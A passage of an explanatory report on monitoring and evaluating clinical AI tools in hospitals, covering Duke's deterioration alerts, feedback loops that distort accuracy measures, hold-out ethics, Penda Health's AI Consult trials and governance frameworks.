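The tool covers units for patients who need closer attention than an ordinary ward provides but do not need intensive care. Every 20 minutes, it estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. If the risk is above the threshold, the software pages the charge nurse of the hospital's Patient Response Team.

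By mid-April 2026, the tool had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays, or nearly three per stay. DIHI reports a rate of 8.7 pages a day, but 3,966 pages over about 320 days is about 12 a day. The lower figure may come from a recent period, after Duke reduced repeat pages.

The nurses helped DIHI make two changes. For one, Duke made the software wait six hours instead of four before paging again about the same patient. A patient whose risk stays high all day can now trigger four pages instead of six. But if a patient suddenly gets worse an hour after the first page, the software won't page the nurse again for five hours.

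The second change excluded patients on comfort care, whose treatment aims to relieve symptoms rather than prolong life. The model may well have predicted correctly that these patients would get worse, but they usually don't need a rapid response. An accuracy check could have missed this problem because many of these alerts would have counted as correct. Excluding these patients could even lower the measured positive predictive value (PPV).

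Duke is also considering adding clinical flags to the pages to suggest why a patient may be deteriorating. The Sepsis Watch nurses had to work out the reason from the chart.

Duke Raleigh Hospital started using the tool on 6 January 2026 and had received 190 pages about 73 hospital stays by April. A nurse reads the chart, examines the patient, and calls the rapid response team or tells a doctor if necessary. The nurse then writes a note and adds the patient to a list for further visits over the next 24 hours. The team leaders compare the number of pages with the number of notes to see how often repeated pages lead to any action.

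At Duke Regional Hospital, DIHI logged 119 notifications from January to March 2026 while it was still planning the launch. It was comparing these notifications with deaths, emergency calls and transfers to intensive care. It planned to use the results, along with the number of patients the nurses could handle, to set separate thresholds for this hospital.

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a similar limit on staff time. In its sepsis example, a physician assistant can monitor only a fixed number of patients per shift and takes them in the order the software flags them. If the alert threshold is too low, patients at moderate risk can fill those places before the software flags someone sicker.

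DIHI was working with Duke's Department of Population Health Sciences to study whether the alerts prevent deterioration. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so it is not yet known whether patients benefit.

### How a team notices a change

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes that senior clinicians and safety staff review a tool every week or month, and again after an incident or a software update. They can track several kinds of information, but each kind can miss problems.

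| What the team tracks | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, averages and missing values of the inputs | A broken data feed or new laboratory equipment | Whether the change affects the predictions |
| Average score and number of alerts per day | A different mix of patients, or more work for staff | Whether the alerts are correct |
| Calibration: whether about 30 of every 100 patients with a 30% risk deteriorate | Scores that are too high or too low | The effect of treatment that the alerts prompted |
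| Dismissed alerts, IT requests and staff complaints | Alerts that are correct but useless | Patients whom the tool never flagged |

A team can track inputs and alert counts immediately, but it can't measure calibration and PPV until it knows what happened to the patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) points out that this information can arrive late or never. It also warns that a model can perform badly for some ethnic groups while its overall accuracy stays the same.

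Small changes in PPV are hard to tell from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 35% at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital needs to know the outcomes of about 1,470 flagged patients before the drop and as many after it. Duke University Hospital took almost eleven months to reach 1,437 flagged stays. At its early rate, Duke Raleigh would need more than five years to collect enough patients for one group. Detecting a drop from 40% to 20% would take only about 80 patients in each group, so small hospitals can still notice large drops.

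In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals too often monitor tools by hand, irregularly and only after a problem appears. They propose separate statistical tests, one for changes in the data and one for worse performance. Keeping the tests separate would stop a team from retraining a model merely because its patients had got older. They also cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after launch.

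Tools that write text are harder to monitor because there is no simple count of correct answers. In the Wisconsin trial of ambient scribes, a second language model graded the notes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that a grading model can change too, for example when its developer updates it. If the grades drop, the notes may have got worse or the grading model may have become stricter. Regrading the same old notes can show whether the grading model has changed, but clinicians also have to review new notes because the old ones may not resemble current patients' notes.

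Staff complaints don't require a large sample, but staff need somewhere to send them. The patient safety organisation ECRI now lets healthcare providers report problems with AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Reports from many hospitals could reveal a fault that each had seen only once.

### When success looks like failure

When an alert works, the tool's accuracy becomes harder to monitor, because staff prevent some of the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra help. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is 40%. If staff respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of the 40 cases, the records show only 20 deteriorations among the flagged patients. The measured PPV falls to 20%, although the model is as good as before.

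Sensitivity seems to fall too. If another ten patients deteriorate without a flag, the true sensitivity is 40 of 50, or 80%, but the records show 20 of 30, or 67%. A hospital that looked only at these figures might switch off a tool that prevents 20 deteriorations per 1,000 patients.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They varied the share of previously untreated flagged patients whom staff treated, and the share of those treatments that worked. As both shares approached 100%, the measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, much worse than chance, although the model never changed.

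Retraining the model on these records can make it dangerous. In the example, patients with the warning pattern have a 40% risk without extra help, but a 20% risk in the records because staff gave them that help. If the alert threshold is 30%, the retrained model no longer flags these patients. Staff then don't give the extra help, and 40 of every 100 such patients deteriorate instead of 20.

A harmful model can also look accurate. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After enough such deaths, a retrained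 model predicts that these patients have no chance of survival, even if better equipment could now save some of them.

A change in accuracy after launch is therefore ambiguous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) concludes that a model's performance can improve after deployment without helping patients, or worsen without harming them. To interpret the change, a team also has to know what staff did after each alert. If fewer patients deteriorated than predicted and staff usually acted on the alerts, the alerts may be working. If staff ignored most of them, an error in the model is a more likely explanation.

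### Correcting for what staff did

Ansari and colleagues propose adding the prevented cases back into the calculation. For PPV, their formula amounts to:

true PPV = measured PPV + (deteriorations prevented by the tool ÷ patients flagged)

In the example, this is 20% + 20 ÷ 100 = 40%. Nobody can count the prevented cases directly, so the hospital has to estimate them from how many more patients received treatment because of the tool and how much the treatment reduces their risk. If 40 more patients received a treatment that lowers the risk by 50 percentage points, the estimate is 20 prevented cases.

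The result is only as accurate as that estimate. If the hospital wrongly believes that the treatment lowers the risk by 25 points, it will calculate a PPV of 30% and may conclude that the model has got worse. Doctors also tend to treat the sickest patients first, which can make a useful treatment look ineffective in hospital records. Ansari and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't directly fit Duke's tool, which updates its predictions every 20 minutes.

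Adding treatment to the model as another input can make the problem worse. Because sicker patients get more treatment, an ordinary model may associate treatment with danger and give treated patients even higher scores. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a more careful approach, prediction under intervention, which estimates what would happen to a patient if they received a particular treatment. This works best with data from randomised trials, which hospitals often don't have for the treatments that an alert prompts.

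A hospital could instead measure only whether fewer patients die or need intensive care. This is closer to what matters to patients, but it can't show what to fix. Deaths might stay the same because the model is poor, because staff ignore it or because no effective treatment exists. They might also fall for reasons unrelated to the tool.

### Withholding alerts from some patients

The most direct remedy is to choose some patients at random, called a hold-out set, and not show staff their scores. These patients' records show what happens without the tool, so the hospital can use them to measure the model's accuracy or retrain it safely.

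In the example, if a hospital withholds the alerts for 100 of every 1,000 flagged patients, about 20 of those 100 will suffer a deterioration that an alert would have prevented. In return, the hospital can estimate the PPV to within about ten percentage points.

In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue that hold-out sets are generally necessary for updating models safely, but not acceptable everywhere. They compare Scotland's admissions model with the Epic sepsis model. Family doctors have up to a year to prevent an admission and know much more about the patient than the score reflects, so withholding the score probably does little harm. Sepsis can kill within hours, and patients in hospital may be too ill to give meaningful consent. Chislett and colleagues call a hold-out set for a sepsis model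 "a gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent.

The main argument for hold-out sets is that inaccurate scores harm patients too. A model retrained on misleading records may miss sick patients for years. But this argument justifies a hold-out set only if the hospital needs to retrain the model and has no safer way to do it.

A health service can instead withhold scores from whole hospitals, so that everyone in the same hospital gets the same care, but a patient's treatment then depends on where they live. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients, and a model trained on their data may work badly for everyone else.

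Chislett and colleagues' objection is weaker before a hospital knows whether the alerts help. The best time for a comparison is therefore at launch, when patients without the tool get the care that everyone had before. A hospital system that introduces a tool in stages, as Kaiser did, can compare the hospitals that have it with those still waiting. Duke's hospitals also started using its deterioration alerts at different times, but they differ in size, and Duke doesn't seem to have chosen the order at random.

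### Which hospitals can test their tools

The federal survey that found predictive AI in 71% of US hospitals in 2024 also asked how those hospitals evaluated it. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report these results for hospitals with predictive AI:

| | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
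|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated for accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Evaluated for bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Only about 3% to 5% of hospitals said that they did not do these checks, but up to a fifth did not know. The survey usually went to the hospital's chief information officer, who should know whether anyone was checking the tools.

The share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* similarly reports a study in which 44% of hospitals tested models for bias on their own data in 2023, and 61% tested for accuracy.

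These figures seem to contradict *From Algorithm to Bedside*, which states that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated after launch. Both could be right, because a hospital that looked once at the alert counts for a few models could answer yes to the survey, although that is hardly systematic re-evaluation. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and the survey did not check their answers.

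Small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals were less likely to report testing their models locally. Healthcare Dive reports that a lack of money may be part of the reason. Small hospitals also have fewer staff who can build models, and those staff can usually test them too. Researchers tested the Sepsis Watch model at Summa Health, a community health system. STAT News' *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025) reports that a system like Summa would struggle, without a large investment, to show whether alerts change doctors' decisions or get patients antibiotics sooner.

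Even with more money, a rural hospital that flags one patient every two days would need about eight years to collect data on 1,470 flagged patients. It could pool its data with other hospitals that use the same version of the model, but the result would be an average across all of them and might not apply to its own patients.

In 74% of hospitals, more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. A special committee was accountable in 66% and department leaders in 60%. IT staff were accountable in only 41%, although they are often the first to know that a data feed or software version has changed.

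### Pausing and withdrawing tools

The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported receiving too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) attributes the decision to the university without naming a person or committee. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the paper, headed the health system's Clinical Intelligence Committee, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

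The researchers later checked the nurses' complaint against data from Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this alone can't explain the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be a rate of only 14%. The rest of the increase probably came from new patients with COVID-19. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, but they note that hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, which often needs different treatment from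 COVID-19. Pausing the alerts could therefore make sense even if the model was accurate.

Hospitals also drop tools for more ordinary reasons. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*, Sha Edathumparampil, chief digital and information officer of Baptist Health South Florida, says the health system abandoned software meant to direct patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it. Nine times out of ten it recommended urgent or emergency care to people who had better options, so following its advice would have sent more people to emergency departments.

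Another tool was not accurate enough to save work. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine ended a trial of AI for its cancer registry, its database of cancer cases, because accuracy never got much above 80%. If one entry in five is wrong and nobody knows which, staff have to check them all. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, also by Bruce, describes hospitals that dropped tools because patients ignored them or Epic had made them redundant.

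Hospitals don't always withdraw a tool that gets poor results. An executive at John Muir Health in California told Becker's that it had kept some AI projects that were little used or fell short of expected results, because the vendors were still improving them. This can be sensible for a pilot, but without a deadline or a target, a hospital can keep a poor tool indefinitely while it waits for the next version.

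Some hospitals now decide how to switch a tool off before they launch it, according to Bruce (2026) in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a tool when essential data are missing or its performance falls outside limits set in advance. For tools that help prevent the events they predict, those limits can't depend on measured PPV alone, because prevention lowers PPV and the hospital may switch off a tool that is working. The plan also has to cover patients' care after the tool is switched off. If Duke suspended its deterioration alerts overnight, the charge nurse would need to know at once that the absence of a page no longer meant low risk, and somebody would have to check the patients the software had been monitoring.

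## What a hospital should measure

A hospital can keep a model accurate for years without finding out whether it helps anyone. Accuracy affects which patients the software flags, but whether those patients do better also depends on who gets the alert, what they do about it and whether the treatment works.

### Why accuracy is not benefit

Suppose two hospitals each have 100 patients who will deteriorate unless somebody intervenes. The number of patients an alert helps is:

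patients helped = 100 × share flagged × share of flags delivered × share acted on × share helped by the action

A flag counts as delivered if it reaches someone who can respond while there is still time.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged (sensitivity) | 80% | 70% |
| Flags delivered in time | 90% | 95% |
| Delivered flags acted on | 50% | 90% |
| Patients helped by the action | 30% | 30% |
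| Patients helped per 100 at risk | about 11 | about 18 |

Hospital B helps about two-thirds more patients than Hospital A, although its tool is less sensitive. Hospital A would still help only 13 or 14 patients if it bought a model that flagged every patient at risk. It would help 19 if its staff acted on 90% of the alerts they already get.

Each share in this example covers only the patients who got through the previous step. The example assumes that acting on an alert helps patients equally in both hospitals, which may be wrong. Hospital B's staff might respond to every alert, including those about patients they were already treating. If their response then helped only 15% of patients, Hospital B would help nine patients, fewer than Hospital A. The example also leaves out false alarms, harm from unnecessary treatment and any delay for patients who weren't flagged.

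A hospital can count the first three shares. Before launch, it should measure the share flagged, because successful treatment makes a tool look less sensitive afterwards. The fourth share is harder to measure, because no record shows what would have happened to a treated patient without the alert. The hospital has to estimate it by comparing similar patients with and without the tool.

The shares also affect each other. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) points out that staff soon learn to ignore a model whose flags are mostly wrong, which lowers the share of flags they act on.

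### Measures and where to find them

These measures suit a tool that flags patients or reads images. For an AI scribe or a scheduling tool, a hospital would replace the rows about flags with the share of drafts that staff correct.

| What to measure | Source of data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome the tool should improve, such as deaths within 30 days | Electronic health record (EHR), death register | Other changes can improve it too |
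| Overtreatment, such as antibiotics for patients without an infection | Pharmacy and imaging records, chart review | Reviewers disagree about who needed treatment |
| Flags raised, delivered and acted on, with times | Software, paging and order logs | The doctor may have planned the order anyway |
| Minutes and interruptions, by staff role | Observation, time sampling, call logs | Brief tasks go uncounted |
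| Waits and outcomes of patients without a flag | EHR timestamps | The delay may fall on another ward |
| All of the above by age, sex, ethnicity and language | Registration data | Small groups vary a lot by chance |
| Skill without the tool | Planned sessions with the tool off | Patients may differ between sessions |
| Staff turnover | Personnel records, exit interviews | People leave for many reasons |
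| Complaints and overrides, with reasons | Incident reports, software log | Staff may have given up complaining |
| Full cost, including repair work | Invoices, timesheets, the minutes above | Savings may appear in another budget |

A list from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) includes several of these measures, such as override rates, readmissions and time saved. A hospital that measures only the time a tool saves will miss the time it adds, often for different people.

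Patients' reactions are a poor guide to overtreatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) found that 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate medicines at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. Patients who expect a drug may be satisfied when they get one, whether or not they need it. A hospital therefore has to ask clinicians to review a sample of charts.

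Patients without a flag can be worse off because they share nurses, scanners and beds with flagged patients. Kaiser checked for this by comparing deaths among patients who had never triggered an alert. A hospital can also check whether unflagged patients wait longer for the rapid response team (RRT) or a scan than similar patients did before the launch.

Differences between groups can arise at any step, even if the model is equally accurate for everyone, so checking the model alone can miss them. Suppose the software flags 80% of at-risk patients in two groups and delivers 90% of the flags, but staff act on 60% of alerts about patients who speak their language and 40% of alerts about patients who don't. If the action helps 30% of the patients who receive it in each group, the tool helps 13 of every 100 at-risk patients in the first group and nine in the second.

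Work after the launch can make up much of the total time a hospital spends on an AI tool. At ten minutes per card, the calls about Sepsis Watch take about 1,280 hours a year. At that rate, they would take about six years to add up to the 8,000 hours Duke spent building and launching the tool. A hospital that buys a finished product skips most of the building, so work after the launch makes up a larger share of its total hours.

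### Counting work that nobody records

Logs don't record work such as a nurse reading a chart before deciding how to phone a doctor. The most direct way to measure this work is to follow staff through their shifts and time what they do. Observation also reveals problems nobody thought to look for. Penda's team shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found that the software often responded too slowly to be useful, which had not happened in testing. But an observer can follow only one person at a time, and people may work differently when watched.

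Time sampling is a cheaper method, in which a phone prompts staff at random moments to choose what they are doing from a short list. If 20 of 400 answers involve the tool, it takes up about 5% of working time, or 36 minutes of a 12-hour shift. The margin of error is about 15 minutes either way, and larger if a few nurses gave most of the answers. With 1,600 answers, it shrinks to about eight minutes. The prompts also interrupt work, and a nurse who is resuscitating a patient won't answer one, so the method tends to miss the busiest moments.

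Call and message logs cover every shift and cost almost nothing to collect. They record how often an RRT nurse rang the emergency department and for how long, but not conversations in the corridor. EHR logs show when somebody opened a chart, but not whether anyone read it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when data that a system produces as a by-product can support claims about how well it works. A hospital could check the call logs from a few shifts against an observer's notes before relying on the rest.

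Interviews are good for finding tasks but poor for measuring how long they take. Duke's nurses could explain that they grouped calls and avoided shift changes, which a log would not reveal. But the Hawaii clinicians who used ambient scribes thought they had saved far more evening work than the software recorded. It makes sense to interview staff first, use their answers to build the list of tasks for time sampling, and follow the trend with logs. The first count has to happen before the tool launches.

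Managers can use the same data for surveillance. A log of how long nurses spend on calls also shows which nurse takes longest, and a manager may use it to set a limit on call length. Kaiser's call-centre nurses already object to such limits. Nurses who expect to be ranked may cut calls short or stop recording difficult ones, which would also make the log useless for evaluation.

Hospitals can reduce this risk if they report results by role, delete individual records after the analysis and agree with staff beforehand that nobody will be disciplined over the data. Removing names is not enough in a small team. At Duke, one nurse per shift carried the Sepsis Watch tablet, so anyone with the rota could work out who made each call.

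### What each study design can show

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent period | Accuracy on local patients and the number of alerts to expect | Staff never respond, so it can't show benefit |
| Before-and-after comparison | Whether outcomes changed after the launch | Other changes may be responsible |
| Regression discontinuity | The effect of an alert on patients near the threshold | The sickest patients may respond differently |
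| Stepped-wedge trial (units start in random order) | The effect of the tool while every unit eventually gets it | Outcomes may change over time anyway |
| Cluster-randomised trial (chance decides which units or clinicians get the tool) | The effect compared with ordinary care at the same time | It needs many units, and patients and staff move between them |
| Ethnography alongside a trial | Why the tool helped or failed, and who did unrecorded work | It can't measure the size of the effect |

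Duke used a silent period and then planned a before-and-after comparison, which it registered in advance. Registration prevents a hospital from choosing its main outcome after seeing the results, but it can't rule out other causes of a change.

A stepped-wedge trial suits hospitals that can't launch everywhere at once. It resembles Kaiser's staged launch, except that every unit's place in the order is random. The analysis has to adjust for time, because most of the data with the tool come from later months. It also has to allow for learning, because assuming the same effect from the first day can give a misleading estimate if nurses need half a year to use the alerts well.

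A randomised trial that finds no benefit can't show whether the model was poor, the alerts came late or staff ignored them. An ethnographer, who spends long periods watching staff work and discussing it with them, may find out by studying a few of the same wards. Interviews with staff served a similar purpose in the English study of chest X-ray software.

Trials in working hospitals rarely go as planned. The researchers who tested CONCERN, the icon based on nurses' charting, had intended to follow each unit's results over time, starting six months before the launch. They dropped this analysis because so many patients moved between units (Rossetti, 2024, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*). They had also planned to release a new version of the model every three months, in case nurses charted differently once they knew software was using their notes. An interim check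 found no need for this, so the trial tested a single version throughout. A hospital that updates its tool during a trial has to work out which version produced the result.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda's study is a useful model because it measured how clinicians responded to the software as well as how often they made mistakes. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. The software, AI Consult, uses a language model to review the notes each time the clinician finishes a section of the record, then shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice the clinician may open. Red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can then ignore. An earlier version gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

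From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the rest, so Korom and colleagues could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. The analysis covers 39,579 visits. (The paper's summary gives 39,849, but its two groups don't add up to that.) Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits.

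In the first month, the warnings changed little. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the last response to some part of the record was still red. That share was 35% to 40% in both groups, even though only one group could see the warnings. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases in teaching sessions and told each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

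| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (could be chance) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (could be chance) | 12.7% |

The later figures imply that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so most of the errors remained.

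Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for much of the improvement, but Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its warnings during the first month, and their study can't separate the effects of these changes. The increase in the effect on treatment errors falls just short of statistical significance, by a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals. To test coaching alone, Penda would have had to give everyone the improved software and coach a random half of them.

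Some of the improvement may also be in the notes rather than the care. The software and the raters both judged what clinicians wrote. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and adding a missing detail can clear a red warning without changing anything for the patient. Penda did check its measure against physicians' ratings. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose treatment section ended in red and 34% of those that ended in green. But the colour had no clear relation to errors in the choice of tests.

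Visits also took longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If the average visit grew by as much, Penda's 400,000 visits a year would take almost 23,000 more hours of clinicians' time. Patients reported similar results in both groups. In a follow-up call after eight days, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

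Running software on patients during their care without showing clinicians its warnings raises an ethical problem. In one case, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician who didn't have access to AI Consult. The software produced several red warnings that nobody saw, and the patient died. Seeing the warnings might have made no difference, and many others like them would have been false alarms. But a hospital that runs software this way should decide beforehand whether anybody will look at the most serious warnings.

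### The later trial at Penda

A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes began four days after the rollout study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe randomly assigning 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses.

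Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjusting is reasonable because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. But the adjustment reversed the direction of the result, so the evidence for a benefit is weak.

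The trial was designed to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect of any software. Detecting a drop from 2% to 1.6% would take about 52,000 patients, assuming, as the trial did, that similarity among patients of the same clinician raises the required number by half. If each clinician saw 90 patients, the trial would need nearly 580 clinicians. Simulations suggested that detecting an effect on hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer, would take more than 100,000 patients.

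An expert panel rated the notes written with AI Consult as better in diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, reports this finding, although the trial's main outcome did not differ significantly. Better notes may eventually lead to healthier patients, but the trial doesn't show that they do.

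The trial added no incentives to use the tool. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. As in Hospital A, much of the possible benefit may have been lost because alerts did not always lead to action. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have used AI Consult during the earlier rollout and learned from it, which would make the groups more alike. A trial that coached only one group could show whether coaching changes patient outcomes.

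Penda's safety reports are another reason to use several sources of data. During the rollout, staff filed 12 reports, and reviewers found none in which the advice had caused harm, though voluntary reports miss harm that nobody notices. An internal audit of 100 visits with the earlier version had also found no harmful advice. But *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), a larger audit, identified harmful recommendations in 115 visits, or 7.8%, and 67 of them ended up in the final notes. At that rate, an audit of 100 visits would almost certainly find some, so the reviewers probably used different standards, and the software may have changed between audits.

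The model itself cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. Agweyu and colleagues call this a positive sign but accept that including the full cost of running the tool would complicate the comparison. The four cents doesn't include the cost of integrating the software or of the coaching that Penda had found necessary.

### What the main frameworks cover

NASSS (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability) is a framework for explaining why health technologies spread or fail. Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues developed it in *Beyond Adoption* (2017) because so many promising technologies were never adopted or were soon abandoned. *Contextual Factors That Impact the Implementation of Patient Portals* lists its seven domains: the illness, the technology, its value, the intended users, the organisation, the wider system and adaptation over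 time. Evaluators rate each domain as simple, complicated or complex. For Sepsis Watch, the illness would count as complex because experts disagree about who has sepsis.

This makes NASSS the strongest of these frameworks on repair work. Hospitals can use it to help explain why half of Hospital A's alerts lead to no action, but not to determine whether acting on them would help patients. They also tend to use it too late. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* describes a four-year evaluation that used NASSS from the start and notes that studies of AI rarely do so.

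DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting small, early studies of AI decision support in live care. It covers accuracy, how people use the tool, and what goes wrong. But these studies are usually too small to show an effect on deaths, and the checklist doesn't cover what a hospital should keep measuring after the study ends.

Stanford's FURM assessments, named for fair, useful and reliable models, help a hospital decide whether to adopt a tool. They combine an ethical review with financial projections and simulations of how useful the tool would be in practice. This is close to the calculation for Hospitals A and B. But a simulation uses estimates, so the hospital has to check after launch whether staff act on as many alerts as estimated.

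US hospitals are most likely to encounter the guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits many of them, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which they published in September 2025, recommends regular testing, checks for bias, an AI dashboard, relevant outcome measures and a way to report harm. It advises hospitals to check a tool more often the closer it is to clinical decisions, and to use existing safety committees where possible.

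The guidance says that AI can disrupt workflows, but its list for monitoring doesn't include staff time, interruptions or work that moves to other people. It also doesn't recommend a comparison with patients treated without the tool. A hospital could follow every recommendation without finding out whether its nurses were spending three hours a day on useless alerts.

Later publications fill some of these gaps. In May, CHAI (2026) released playbooks covering eight areas, including the staff and money needed to oversee AI. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) recommends a silent evaluation, then a small pilot to assess usefulness and adoption, and later an audit to decide whether to keep the tool. Duke-Margolis (2026), Duke University's health policy institute, argues in a white paper that risk management should cover workflow, training and usability as well as the model.

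In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate that covers a hospital's use of AI in general. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that it does not certify individual tools. Patients should therefore not take it as evidence that a particular sepsis alert works.

### A minimum for small hospitals

Small hospitals can reasonably object that they have no statisticians and too few patients for a trial. CHAI lists limited IT, overstretched compliance teams and high staff turnover among the problems of community health centres. If every hospital had to prove that each tool saves lives, only the largest could use AI.

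A small hospital can measure the first three shares locally and take the share of patients helped by the action from trials elsewhere. This works only if its patients and treatment resemble those in the trials. The following checks would take about 34 hours a year for one alert tool, assuming 15 minutes per chart and rough estimates for the rest.

| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Follow 50 flagged patients from the alert to the treatment, noting any unnecessary treatment | 12.5 |
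| Review 20 patients who deteriorated to see whether they had a flag | 5 |
| Have staff tally minutes and interruptions for a week | 6 |
| Compare one patient outcome with the previous year | 4 |
| Review complaints every three months and decide whether to keep the tool | 6 |

The hospital should do the first tally before the launch. It should choose the 50 flagged patients at random and record their age, sex and language, although a sample this small can reveal only large differences between groups.

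Fifty charts are enough to find a serious problem. If staff acted on half of the alerts, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. The hospital could tell that it resembled Hospital A rather than Hospital B, but it couldn't detect an improvement from 50% to 60%. Reviewing 20 deteriorations gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity, so the silent period should provide a better one.

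Comparing outcomes is the weakest part of this minimum. A small hospital has few deaths and much else can change in a year, so the comparison can reveal serious harm but not a modest benefit. If no trial has tested a similar tool, the hospital has no outside evidence to rely on and would do better to wait or to join other hospitals in a stepped-wedge trial. Hospitals in the same group could draw lots for the order in which they launch the tool, which costs little more than an ordinary rollout.

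The hospital also needs the software's logs and should make access to them a condition of the contract. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals buying a tool to discuss who will monitor it. A small hospital has little power to negotiate on its own, which is another reason to buy as part of a group.
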